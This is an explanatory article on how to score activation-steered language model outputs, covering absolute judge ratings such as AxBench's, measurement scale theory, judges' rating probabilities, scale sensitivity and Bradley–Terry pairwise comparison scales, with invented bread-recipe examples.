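# Rating the quality of steered language model outputs: absolute scores, pairwise comparisons and psychophysical scales

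## What steering does to an output and why the result is hard to score

Steering changes a language model's behaviour by intervening in its computation while it writes, most often by adding a vector to its internal activations. Researchers have used it to make models more truthful, less toxic or more cheerful, and in many demonstrations to make a model talk about one topic. To determine whether the steering worked, a person or a second large language model (an "LLM judge") has to read and judge the text. The judge may score one output by itself or choose between two. Researchers can also build a scale from many such judgements with methods from the study of perception. All three procedures are especially hard to use on steered text because steering tends to change more than it should.

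A language model handles text in small pieces, or tokens, and at each of its layers it represents every token as a long list of numbers, the activation. Activation steering changes that list at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector, a direction that represents the attribute the researcher wants (the target attribute), and α is a number that sets the steering strength, which some papers call the steering factor or coefficient. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, obtained a vector from only two prompts by subtracting a model's activations on "Hate" from its activations on "Love". They then added a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model continued unrelated text. A common variant averages over more examples. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your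 LLM Steerable?*, took the mean activation over 50 texts that show an attribute and subtracted the mean over 50 that lack it.

Steering strength has no common unit. On two of the three models Fan and colleagues steered, vectors from a trained classifier needed an α roughly twenty times as large as difference-of-means vectors to produce a comparable effect. "Strength 4" therefore means little outside the set-up it came from, and anyone comparing two steering methods has to compare their outputs.

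Steering is usually compared with two strong alternatives, prompting, where the attribute is requested in words, and fine-tuning, where further training changes the model's weights. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) recounts that simple prompting beat the steering methods tested in AxBench, a large steering benchmark.

### Too little and too much

Steered text has to contain the target attribute, remain readable and answer the request, so counting how often the attribute appears is not enough to score it. Fan and colleagues sorted 1.4 million steered outputs, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts, into three classes. An output is under-steered if the concept is missing, over-steered if the text no longer answers the prompt coherently, and a success if it gives a coherent answer that includes the concept. As the steering strength α increased, under-steering fell steadily and over-steering rose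 steadily, so the success rate rose and then fell. In one example, where the prompt asks what machine learning is and the target concept is emojis, the over-steered answer is a row of emojis.

Averaged over all the strengths tested, between 11 and 23 per cent of outputs succeeded, depending on the model and method. These averages include many strengths nobody would choose in practice, so they understate what a well-tuned method can do. But tuning is awkward because the useful range of α varied a lot between concepts and, to a lesser degree, between prompts.

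A score for the target attribute alone can miss a loss of coherence. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, report that under strong steering the concept score keeps rising even after the text has stopped being coherent. They also rated concept and fluency on scales from 0 to 2 and counted how many of 50 concepts reached both a concept score of at least 1 and a fluency score of at least 0.5, which is not a high bar for fluency. On the small open model Pythia-2.8B, difference-of-means steering reached both thresholds for six concepts.

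*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) shows the same trade-off in a different task, steering a model towards seven types of question. As the steering coefficient increased, the score for the intended type rose and the score for fluency and format fell. The plots connect points only where the fluency and format score stays above 4.0.

An invented example shows what a judge is up against. A user asks for a simple bread recipe, and the target concept is "the sea". The model produces four outputs, of which one line each will do:

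- Unsteered: "Mix 500 g of flour, 7 g of dried yeast, 10 g of salt and 320 ml of water, then knead for ten minutes."
- Low strength: "Mix 500 g of flour, 7 g of dried yeast, 10 g of sea salt and 320 ml of water, then knead for ten minutes."
- Medium strength: "Mix 500 g of flour, 7 g of dried yeast, 10 g of salt and 320 ml of water, then knead until the dough rolls like a slow swell, and let it rise like the tide."
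- High strength: "The sea, the waves of the sea, the sea and the tide, the sea the sea the sea the sea."

The low-strength line is a good recipe that barely evokes the sea. Most readers would say the target is absent, though a careful one might notice the salt. The high-strength line is full of references to the sea, but nobody could bake from it. Most people would presumably prefer the medium one, but to choose it they must weigh the presence of the sea against the quality of the recipe, and a judge who dislikes whimsical recipes could reasonably disagree.

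Bad prose is only one of the unintended changes that steering can cause. Goyal and Daumé separate three things a well-aimed intervention should preserve: fluency and unrelated abilities, control properties closely related to the one being steered, and those same control properties when the model gets a different kind of input. A judge reading four lines about bread can check only part of the first.

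### The first scores

Turner and colleagues steered the model GPT-2-XL with a wedding vector and checked whether its continuations contained any of nine wedding-related words, such as "bride" and "honeymoon". More than 90 per cent did when they steered at the best layer, against about 2 per cent without steering. They also measured side effects. When they steered the model OPT away from toxic language, its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but its disfluency score, where lower is better, rose from 8.9 to 13.8, and the relevance of its text to the prompt fell from 0.369 to 0.329. They leave readers to judge whether the drop in toxicity was worth the loss of fluency and relevance.

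Soon afterwards, the LessWrong post *Experiments in Evaluating Steering Vectors* replaced counting with scoring by a language model. Daujotas steered GPT-2-XL towards weddings and asked the larger GPT-3 whether each continuation mentioned or talked about them. He limited GPT-3's reply to a single token and used the probability of "Yes" as the score, a continuous number from 0 to 1. He had ChatGPT propose candidate vectors, held the coefficient fixed, and ranked the candidates by score. The three best did well on different prompts, so he added them together at a third of the strength each, and the combined vector outscored all three.

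A commenter then called the winning texts "monomaniacal". One prompt was a sentence about science as an antidote to superstition, but the continuations dropped science and went straight to weddings. The commenter suggested a lower coefficient. Daujotas agreed with the criticism and explained that he had aimed for monomania to see whether automatic scoring would work at all. He thought the next step would be to work out what a person would want to see in a completion. His judge, GPT-3, was set up only to detect weddings, so it could not mark a continuation down for abandoning its prompt.

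### What arithmetic a score permits

A number like 0.8 invites arithmetic, and it isn't obvious which arithmetic is legitimate. The classic treatment comes from a psychologist who worked on the measurement of loudness, Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. To measure, on his broad definition, is to assign numerals to things according to rules, and the rules determine what one may do with the numerals afterwards. His test is to ask which relabellings would leave the scale as good as before. A statistic is appropriate if it survives all of them. (At the bottom he put nominal scales, where numerals serve only as names, like the numbers on football shirts.)

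| Scale | What the numbers fix | Harmless relabellings | Permitted arithmetic | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any that keeps the order | Medians, percentiles | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and equal differences | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Also differences, means, standard deviations | Degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | Also equal ratios, from a true zero | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | Also ratios such as "twice as much" | Length |

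Judges of steered text often use a scale such as 0 for absent, 1 for somewhat present and 2 for fully present. These descriptions only establish an order, so the numbers 0, 1 and 5 would fit them equally well. Suppose method A earns grades of 1, 1 and 1 on three requests, and method B earns 0, 0 and 2. A has the higher mean, by 1 to 0.67. If "fully present" is scored 5 instead of 2, B has the higher mean, by 1.67 to 1. The median is 1 for A and 0 for B on either scale.

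Stevens allowed ordinal scores to be averaged. He granted the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results, but warned that the means are wrong to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal. Statisticians have objected to his whole classification of scales. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complained that people who apply it ignore the classical criticisms and several decades of progress in data analysis. By contrast, *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that leaderboards which treat ordinal judge scores as interval data produce systematic reversals in estimated effects, and that collecting more scores cannot fix the error. It describes an alternative statistical model that estimates the thresholds between grades instead of assuming they are equally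 spaced.

The dispute matters less for some comparisons. If one method's share of outputs at or above each grade is at least as large as the other's, its mean cannot be lower under any numbering that keeps the grades in order, so the mean is a safe guide to which method is better. Methods A and B above fail this check, since A has more outputs at 1 or higher but B has more at 2. Which of them has the higher mean therefore depends on the unknown spacing between grades. Steering can easily produce this pattern, because one method may add a little of the target to every output while another does very well on a few prompts and fails on the rest.

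A finer-grained number has the same problem. A count of wedding words is a ratio scale for words, so a text with eight has twice as many as a text with four, but it isn't necessarily twice as much about weddings. Daujotas's score is limited in the same way. A rise from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the probability that GPT-3 answers "Yes", but that probability may depend more on how plain the wedding reference is than on how much of the text it takes up.

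### Reliability and validity

Even a perfect ratio scale can measure the wrong thing. Psychologists call a measuring instrument reliable if repeated measurements give the same result, and valid if it measures what its users mean to measure.

A judge that scored the bread outputs by counting the word "sea" would be perfectly reliable, since the count never varies, but close to useless as a measure of how well the steering worked. It would give the unsteered output 0, the low-strength output 1 for "sea salt", the medium-strength output 0 because it mentions a swell and a tide but not "sea", and the high-strength output 7. It would therefore rank the high-strength gibberish first, and the recipe with sea salt above the one with sea imagery.

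LLM judges fail less crudely, but they can fail in the same way. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that a thermometer stuck on one reading is perfectly stable. They tested seven LLM judges on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence, using pairs of texts that differ by an edit. Some edits altered only wording or register and should not have changed the verdict. Others were tiny but changed the right answer, for instance by widening the claim from one river basin to all of them. Human annotators decided which direction each of these edits went. When set to be at least 90 per cent stable, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5 per cent of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9 per cent of the edits that mattered.

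Part of that gap comes from the setting, because a judge with a higher threshold for changing its verdict will be both steadier and less sensitive. Overclaiming in science is also subtler than the presence of the sea, but the test carries over easily. Removing the swell and the tide from the medium-strength recipe should lower its score for the sea, while rewording the kneading instructions should leave that score unchanged. Running the same judge twice on the same text doesn't test either response.

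Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) were also mainly worried about validity in their early critique of the field, *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. They argued that researchers had relied too much on subjective demonstrations, and they named four properties an evaluation should have.

First, steering should be evaluated in open-ended generation, where people will use the model. Pres and colleagues steered a model to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts changes to itself. They used Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages activation differences over many pairs of multiple-choice answers. When they asked the steered model to authorise a more formal tone, it agreed if given options A and B, but without them it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

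The second is attention to the model's confidence. A model steered towards short-sighted choices completed a sentence by choosing to wait a year for a better car. At the deciding word, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so although the output looks like a failure, another random draw could easily have produced the short-sighted choice.

Third, scores should be comparable across behaviours. Counting wedding words can measure steering towards weddings, but there is no such word list for something as abstract as truthfulness. Fourth, scores should be compared with a baseline, since the unsteered model may already show the target. Pres and colleagues acknowledged that most existing metrics already met this condition. Fan and colleagues later accounted for the baseline by discarding every prompt-concept pair for which the unsteered output already counted as a success.

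Pres and colleagues proposed writing two continuations for each of 50 prompts, one that shows the behaviour and one that opposes it, and measuring how steering shifts the likelihood the model assigns to each. On the Llama 2 7B Chat model, a method for increasing truthfulness worked as intended. Among the quarter of continuations where the unsteered model's preference was weakest, the truthful ones became more likely and the untruthful ones less likely, by 0.08 each in normalised log-likelihood. Steering for corrigibility gave erratic shifts. Steering for short-sightedness made both kinds of continuation less likely, which is hard to call a success. They concluded that some interventions were weaker than earlier reports had suggested.

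The procedure is quantitative and needs no judge at scoring time, but GPT-4 wrote the continuations, so the steered model never produces any text during the test. A steering strength that would turn a bread recipe into "the sea the sea the sea" could therefore pass unnoticed if it raised the likelihood of the right prewritten answer. To catch that failure, someone has to grade text that the steered model writes itself.

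## Absolute ratings, one attribute at a time

The most direct way to grade steered text is to give a judge one output at a time and ask for a number on a fixed scale. These absolute ratings require fewer judgments than comparing every pair of outputs. If twelve methods each answer a request, the judge makes twelve ratings instead of 66 comparisons. Adding a thirteenth method takes one more rating instead of twelve more comparisons, and the judge doesn't have to redo the earlier ratings.

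A rating can also have a stated meaning. If 2 means that the concept is fully incorporated, a method that averages 0.2 is doing badly, regardless of how other methods score. Comparisons alone can't show this, because a method can win most of its comparisons even when all the methods are bad.

### The AxBench protocol

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, used ratings of this kind to compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning on a large scale. They steered two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each, which makes four tasks. For each task they took 500 concepts from a public list of machine-written labels, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment". The procedure for one concept is:

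1. Draw ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of requests to chatbots.
2. Have the steered model answer each instruction at 14 steering strengths, in up to 128 tokens.
3. Have an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, rate every answer in three separate calls, for the concept, the instruction and fluency, each time with 0, 1 or 2.
4. Combine the three ratings with a harmonic mean, choose the best strength on five of the instructions and report the score on the other five.

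Testing one steering method on one task produces 70,000 answers and requires 210,000 judge calls. GPT-4o mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. If each call uses about 400 input tokens and 100 output tokens, all the calls together cost roughly $25.

The judge receives different material in each call. For the concept rating, it gets the concept and the answer, without the instruction, and must ignore grammar and logical coherence. For the instruction rating, it gets the instruction and the answer, without the concept, and considers only whether the answer is on topic. For the fluency rating, it gets only the answer. None of the three ratings covers correctness, so a bread recipe with 500 g of salt and 10 g of flour could earn full marks for instruction and fluency.

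Wu and colleagues had also tried a single prompt that contained both the instruction and the concept, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. Hiding the instruction prevents this. They added the fluency rating because fragments that touch on both the concept and the instruction, such as "Bread sea flour sea knead", would otherwise do well on the first two ratings even though they make no sense to a person. In all three calls the judge has to write a short explanation before its rating, which Wu and colleagues found much better than asking for the number straight away. They report no figures for these design choices, so how much each one helps is unclear.

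The main results, averaged over the four tasks, were:

| Method | How it works | Overall score (0–2) | Win rate against sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another model writes a prompt that asks for the concept | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuning that learns an edit to the activations | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning that learns a small update to the weights | 0.615 | 82.5% |
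| ReFT-r1 | Steering with a vector trained to detect and produce the concept | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference of means | Steering with the gap between two average activations | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Steering with a direction found without labelled examples | 0.165 | 50.0% |

Prompting's score rose the most with the larger model, from about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B to about 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B. Wu and colleagues calculated the win rates from the same ratings, without asking a judge to compare two outputs. For each concept, the method with the higher overall score won, and a tie counted as half a win.

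Because these scores have a stated meaning, they can show that a method usually fails, which a win rate against another method cannot. Difference of means beats sparse autoencoders more often than not, but its average overall score is 0.239. The lowest overall score above zero is 1, for a 1 on each attribute, so at least three quarters of its answers got a 0 for the concept, the instruction or fluency.

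Wu and colleagues also print some rated answers to a request to explain natural selection, where the target concept is positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences. One answer, steered with a sparse autoencoder, says that natural selection "was a resounding success" and praises the attendees. It got 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, which seems about right. Another, steered strongly with ReFT-r1, describes sunshine, laughter and a picnic without mentioning evolution. Its printed scores are 0 for the concept and 2 for the instruction, nearly the opposite of what most readers would give. The example before it in the paper has exactly the same scores, so this may be a copying error rather than a misjudgement.

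Old ratings remain comparable with new ones only while the judge and the test set stay the same. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that removes incidental features, such as topic and writing style, from a steering vector. It reused AxBench's judge prompts, with the open model Qwen2.5-32B as the judge. On Gemma-2-9B, ordinary difference-of-means steering scored 0.48, against 0.32 and 0.16 at the two layers in AxBench. The layer and the set of concepts also differed, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gap comes from the judge. To add a method to AxBench's table, researchers have to use AxBench's judge or rerate everything.

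### How the wording changes the measure

A score can be unclear even when its meaning is written down. On AxBench's concept scale, 1 means the concept is present "minimally or awkwardly", and 2 means it is incorporated more fully, "with stronger and more natural integration". The scale therefore mixes how much of the concept is present with how naturally it fits, even though the judge has to ignore grammar and coherence.

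Xenos and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked 23 people to rate steered answers on the same scale. Without further guidance, raters marked answers down when the concept was out of place, although this kind of steering is meant to put concepts where they don't belong. The researchers therefore explained that "natural" refers to how the concept is worked into the sentences, not whether it suits the request. Raters also treated bullet points and headings as writing defects, so the researchers added an instruction to ignore formatting. They also replaced "sentence fragment", AxBench's term for the text being rated, with "response" because the original term confused people who were looking at a formatted answer.

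Each rater first saw the answer alone and rated its fluency, then saw the request and rated relevance, and only then saw the concept. Raters couldn't go back, so the concept couldn't influence their fluency ratings. But they had read the request before rating the concept, while AxBench's concept judge isn't shown the request, so the human raters had more reason to care whether the concept suited it. The LLM judge in the same study kept AxBench's original wording, so some of any difference between the human and LLM scores could come from the instructions.

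Another 0–2 scale defines its scores differently. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) steered Steerling-8B, a model they trained to represent named concepts explicitly. Their judge gives a 2 when the concept is clearly present with strong evidence, and the prompt does not include natural integration as a criterion. The judge writes only the rating, with no explanation first. For their tests on emotions and personality traits, Xenos and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100 with five described points, or anchors.

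| Scale | Bottom | In between | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 0–2 | Not present | Present, but minimal or awkward | Fuller, stronger and more natural |
| Xenos and colleagues, human raters, 0–2 | Not present | A passing mention or a single forced word | Woven through the text |
| Madsen and colleagues, 0–2 | Absent | Weak, indirect or minimal | Clearly present, with strong evidence |
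| Xenos and colleagues, LLM judge, 0–100 | Absent | 25 faint, 50 clearly present, 75 strong | Unmistakable or dominant |

The bread recipes from the previous section show how much the wording of a judge's prompt can matter. In the medium-strength recipe, the dough rolls like a slow swell and rises like the tide. A judge with AxBench's prompt might well give this a 2 for natural integration and give "the sea the sea the sea" a 1 for awkwardness. With the Steerling prompt, the imagery could get a 1 as indirect evidence, and the gibberish a 2 because it names the sea repeatedly. On the 0–100 scale, the gibberish could reach 100, since the sea is dominant. A "concept score" of 1.4 out of 2 could therefore measure rather different things in two papers.

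The 0–100 prompt has two other features worth copying. For fluency, it includes three sample texts about the same trip to a shop, scored 15, 55 and 95, to show what the scores mean when only the quality of the prose changes. It also states that a text that does its task is still fully on task when it strongly expresses the target emotion. A riskier feature is that the judge rates emotion, fluency and adherence to the task in a single reply, so one rating can influence the next. Xenos and colleagues tell the judge not to blend the ratings, which may be enough, since the single prompt that failed for Wu and colleagues seems to have asked for one overall rating rather than three. But AxBench rules the problem out by using a separate call for each rating.

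### Using the judge's probabilities

On a scale with three grades, many outputs get the same rating even though the judge may have been close to giving them different ones. An LLM judge offers a way to recover some of the lost detail. Before it writes a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible rating, and the expected score is the average of the ratings weighted by those probabilities:

expected score = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2)

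Suppose a judge rates two of the bread recipes for the presence of the sea, with these invented probabilities:

| Recipe | p(0) | p(1) | p(2) | Most likely rating | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low strength ("sea salt") | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Medium strength (swell and tide) | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1 | 1.35 |

The most likely rating is 1 for both, so a researcher who reads only that rating can't tell them apart, but their expected scores clearly differ. Daujotas's wedding score, the probability that GPT-3 answers "Yes", was the same calculation with "No" scored 0 and "Yes" scored 1.

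Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether the extra detail in the expected score makes it more accurate than the most likely score. They had four LLM judges score pairs of responses that people had already compared, then checked whether the response people preferred got the higher score. A tie counted as half right. Across all their tests, including some in which the judge saw both responses at once, the expected score beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases.

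Expected scores were more accurate than most likely ratings when judges rated each response alone, from 1 to 9, without writing an explanation first. On the RewardBench test set, they raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0 to 88.0 per cent and that of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent. Much of the gain came from breaking ties. Llama's most likely ratings tied on 35 per cent of pairs, and its expected scores favoured the right response in 69 per cent of those pairs. When Wang and colleagues tried a finer scale instead, giving GPT-4o 99 grades rather than nine, its share of ties rose from 17 to 20 per cent.

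Wang and colleagues also found that having the judge explain first often makes its expected score less accurate. The explanation largely settles the rating, so most of the probability falls on one value. With an explanation, the spread of GPT-4o's ratings on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. Llama's expected score was 79.3 per cent accurate without an explanation and 72.7 per cent accurate with one.

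This may not conflict with AxBench, where explaining first helped, because Wu and colleagues used only the rating that the judge wrote down. Wang and colleagues also found a small benefit from explaining (85.1 against 84.0 per cent) when they used GPT-4o's most likely rating. A reasonable rule is to ask for an explanation when only the written rating is available, and to try omitting it when the probabilities are available too. Wang and colleagues tested general response quality rather than the presence of a concept, so anyone applying the rule to steering should check it first.

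AxBench also loses less by ignoring the probabilities than one might expect. Its judge ran at temperature 1.0, so it drew each rating at random according to its probabilities. A single draw is noisy, but the average of thousands of draws comes close to the average expected score. The noise matters more when Wu and colleagues choose a steering strength for one concept, because they have only five answers at each strength.

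Expected scores, like any average of ratings, still assume equal steps between grades. They can also hide a judge's uncertainty, because an even split between 0 and 2 gives the same expected score as complete certainty that the answer deserves a 1.

### When the scale itself changes the score

The main objection to absolute ratings is that the number depends on the scale used, even after conversion to a common range. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, measured this effect with five recent models as judges. They built 16 scales by varying whether decimals were allowed, whether the scale had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, and whether it ran from a negative to a positive number or had no negative values. The judges scored 1,700 news sentences for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity, once with a plain prompt and once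 with a detailed rubric.

To compare scales, they converted each score r on a scale from a to b into a position between 0 and 1:

z = (r − a) / (b − a)

They then compared scales that differed in only one feature. On average, changing the number format or length moved a text's score by 0.098, and introducing negative numbers moved it by 0.085. When they divided the range into equal thirds (low, middle and high), each kind of change moved about a fifth of the texts into a different third.

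Rounding explains part of this. If true positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding them to three points moves them by 0.125 on average, and Jo and colleagues found a shift of 0.146 when they switched between decimals and whole numbers on 3-point scales. But on 21-point scales, rounding would account for only about 0.013 of the 0.078 shift. Some of the rest is probably randomness, since the three open models ran at temperature 1.0 and might have given different scores even on an unchanged scale.

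Toxicity ratings changed the most, with 29 to 40 per cent of comments changing category, depending on the feature, compared with 8 to 10 per cent of film reviews. Toxicity was the only attribute in the study that runs from absent to strong instead of between two opposites, and the judges apparently took 0 to mean "not toxic" wherever it stood on the scale. A mildly toxic comment might then get a 2 both on a scale from 0 to 10 and on one from −5 to +5, which convert to 0.2 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. With decimals allowed, the judges put 47 to 52 per cent of comments in the top third on scales with negative numbers, but only 12 to 22 per cent on scales without them.

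These effects matter for steering research because the presence of a concept also ranges from absent to strong. AxBench's scale has no negative numbers, so it avoids the worst of them, but not all, since at least 29 per cent of the toxicity ratings changed category even when only the format or the length changed.

The detailed rubric changed the average sensitivity by less than 0.01, and more reasoning reduced it only slightly. No single scale length suited every task. Three-point whole-number scales agreed least with human ratings of sentiment, but they matched human labels of political leaning better than 21-point whole-number scales did. Jo and colleagues advise researchers to repeat their main analysis on at least one other scale, to avoid negative numbers for attributes whose lowest level is absence, and to choose between scales using suitable human labels where they exist.

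A benchmark that uses the same judge, prompt and anchors for every method can compare them fairly on one absolute scale, even a harsh one, as long as the scale affects all methods alike. But the spacing of the grades can decide between a method that adds a little of the concept everywhere and one that succeeds on only a few prompts, as the previous section showed. The scales in use space their grades differently. A faint touch of the concept earns half marks on AxBench's scale and a quarter on the 0–100 scale. A method that gives every answer a faint touch therefore scores 50 per cent on the first scale and 25 per cent on the second. A method that makes the concept unmistakable in four answers out of ten scores 40 per cent on both, so it loses on the first scale and wins on the second.

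A different sensible choice of anchors probably wouldn't reverse the largest gaps in AxBench, where prompting scored more than five times as much as sparse autoencoders and won on almost every concept. It could more easily reverse the smaller gap between difference of means (0.239) and sparse autoencoders (0.165). Checking that gap on a second scale would be cheap. The final scores for one method on one task come from 2,500 answers, so rerating them for all three attributes takes 7,500 judge calls, or about a dollar at the prices above.

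## Pairwise comparisons and the scales built from them

In a pairwise comparison, a judge only chooses which of two texts has more of some quality, such as being about the sea, and doesn't have to decide what a rating of 2 means. This avoids the problem of how grades are spaced, which can reverse a close result between absolute ratings. Strict and lenient judges can also make the same choice for every pair, even if they would rate every text differently.

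Comparisons also capture differences that are hard to score. In *JP-TL-Bench*, a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, Lin and Lensenmayer (2026) discuss two accurate translations of a passage about Hyogo Prefecture. The weaker one has a comma where an "and" should be and mentions charms "specific to their land". It is hard to say whether these flaws should lower its score by three points out of 100 or by five. Lin and Lensenmayer report that evaluators readily agree on which translation is better even when they would give different scores.

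Pairwise comparisons can also show differences between good texts that would all get the top grade on an absolute scale. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) measured how boldly the abstracts of 8,485 machine-learning papers state their claims. When an LLM rated overclaiming from 1 to 10, the ratings clustered at 2 and 3. Scores built from comparisons ran from −4.74 to 4.53, roughly in a bell curve. The spread alone is weak evidence that these scores reflect real differences, because random noise would also spread them out, but human majorities agreed with the LLM judge on 88.4 per cent of the 69 pairs they checked.

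### From choices to positions

A list of wins and losses is not yet a scale. The usual way to turn it into one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which places every output on a latent scale, an unobserved line, so that the positions explain the choices as well as possible. It starts by giving each output i a positive strength a_i and assumes that two outputs win against each other in proportion to their strengths:

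P(i beats j) = a_i / (a_i + a_j)

The odds of a win are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. The denominators cancel, which leaves a_i / a_j. Taking logarithms turns this ratio into a difference. With s_i = ln a_i as the position of output i:

ln [P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)] = s_i − s_j

So the log odds that one output beats another equal the distance between them, in units called logits. Solving for the probability gives

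P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

Two outputs at the same position each win half the time, and an output one logit ahead wins 73 per cent of the time. (An older model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone works similarly but uses a bell curve.)

Suppose 100 people compare the steered bread recipes and say only which has more of the sea. The counts are invented:

| Comparison | Wins | Odds | Distance in logits |
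|---|---|---|---|
| Medium strength against low | 75 of 100 | 3 | 1.10 |
| High strength against medium | 90 of 100 | 9 | 2.20 |
| High strength against low | Nobody compared them | 27, predicted | 3.30, predicted |

Adding distances on the scale multiplies the odds, so the model predicts that high beats low with odds of 27 to 1, or about 96 per cent of the time.

Three positions can always fit two results exactly, so only the comparison of high with low tests the model. If high won only 80 of those 100 comparisons, no set of positions would reproduce all three results. The best fit would put medium at 0.66 and high at 2.10 above low. It would predict 66 wins for medium over low, 81 for high over medium and 89 for high over low, whereas the judges gave 75, 90 and 80. A misfit that large would suggest that the judges did not apply the same standard to all three pairs. Perhaps some of them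 decided that the gibberish wasn't about anything when they saw it next to a real recipe.

The line has no absolute zero. Adding 5 to every position doesn't change the distances or the predictions, so researchers set one output to 0 or make the positions sum to 0. Leaderboards often convert logits to the Elo scale used in chess. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) gives the standard formula, 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × s, which puts the medium recipe 191 points above the low one. On both scales, only differences are meaningful. Scores of 3.30 for high and 1.10 for medium don't mean that high is three times as sea-like, and three recipes whose outputs all barely mention the sea could be the same distances apart.

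A pairwise scale has no top category, but an output that wins every comparison has no finite position on it. If high had beaten medium 100 times out of 100, the odds would be 100 to 0, and moving the two farther apart would always improve the fit. The comparisons alone can determine a distance only if judges sometimes disagree, so researchers add an assumption that extreme positions are unlikely. Qiu and colleagues use a bell-shaped prior, and *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* subtracts a small penalty for large positions. The size of the correction can change the result considerably. In a cruder method that adds imaginary wins to both sides, adding half a win to each puts high 5.30 logits above medium, while adding a whole win puts it 4.62 above.

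### Too many pairs, and choices that go in circles

A set of n outputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. AxBench's 14 steering strengths give 91 pairs for one method and one instruction, and five such methods give 70 outputs and 2,415 pairs. Showing each pair in both orders, a common precaution against judges who favour one position, doubles the number of comparisons.

Judges can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no arrangement of points on a line can reproduce. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by how often they beat one fixed opponent. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0 to 8.5 per cent of instructions produced a cycle, and the rate was highest when the three chatbots were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21 to 23 per cent, close to the 25 per cent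 expected from tossing a coin for each pair.

Order bias explains some of these cycles but not all, since GPT-4-Turbo produced them even on instructions where swapping the texts never changed its choice. Xu and colleagues put the rest down to the criteria the judge applies. An invented case shows how reasonable criteria can go in a circle. Take three steered outputs with these merits:

| Output | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
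|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A judge who picks whichever output is better on more attributes will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

The cycles mostly disappear when results are averaged over many instructions, and Xu and colleagues found none in the average win rates of their 20 chatbots. But the ranking still depended on the opponent. Only a fifth of the chatbots kept the same rank when each of the 20 served in turn as the fixed opponent. If a steering paper reports only win rates against one baseline, its ranking can depend on the choice of baseline in the same way.

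Wang and colleagues note that ratings can't produce cycles, because the texts are ranked by their expected scores. They also found that letting the judge explain its choice first made its comparisons more accurate but produced more cycles, so a low cycle rate doesn't guarantee that a judge is accurate.

### Sampled pairs, frozen anchors and juries

The Bradley–Terry model can be fitted without most of the pairs, provided that a chain of comparisons connects all the outputs. The best pairs to keep are those close in quality. The information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a win, so an even contest (0.25) gives nearly three times as much information as one that one side wins 90 per cent of the time (0.09). Xu and colleagues placed a new chatbot on a 20-model leaderboard by comparing it with five opponents near its estimated position instead of all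 19, with almost no loss of agreement with human rankings. In steering, outputs at neighbouring strengths are natural candidates for close pairs. Comparing only neighbours would cut the 91 pairs to 13, although errors would then add up along the chain.

Another remedy is to compare every new output with the same fixed set of texts. For JP-TL-Bench, Lin and Lensenmayer chose 20 anchors from nearly 200 systems, with win rates spaced from about 2 to 96 per cent. A new system translates 70 passages, and the judge compares each translation with each anchor's version. The 1,400 comparisons cost about $7, and the total cost grows in proportion to the number of systems, not with its square. Lin and Lensenmayer fit the model separately for each new system, together with the stored results among the anchors, so adding systems later can't change earlier scores. The scores do depend on the choice of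 anchors and judge, and the default judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is itself one of the anchors.

They also convert positions to a score from 0 to 10, which brings back some of the crowding that comparisons avoid. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash score 9.94 and 9.89, and this gap of 0.05 corresponds to about 0.6 logits. In the middle of the table, a gap of 0.45 between two weaker systems corresponds to less than 0.2 logits. It would be better to report the logits.

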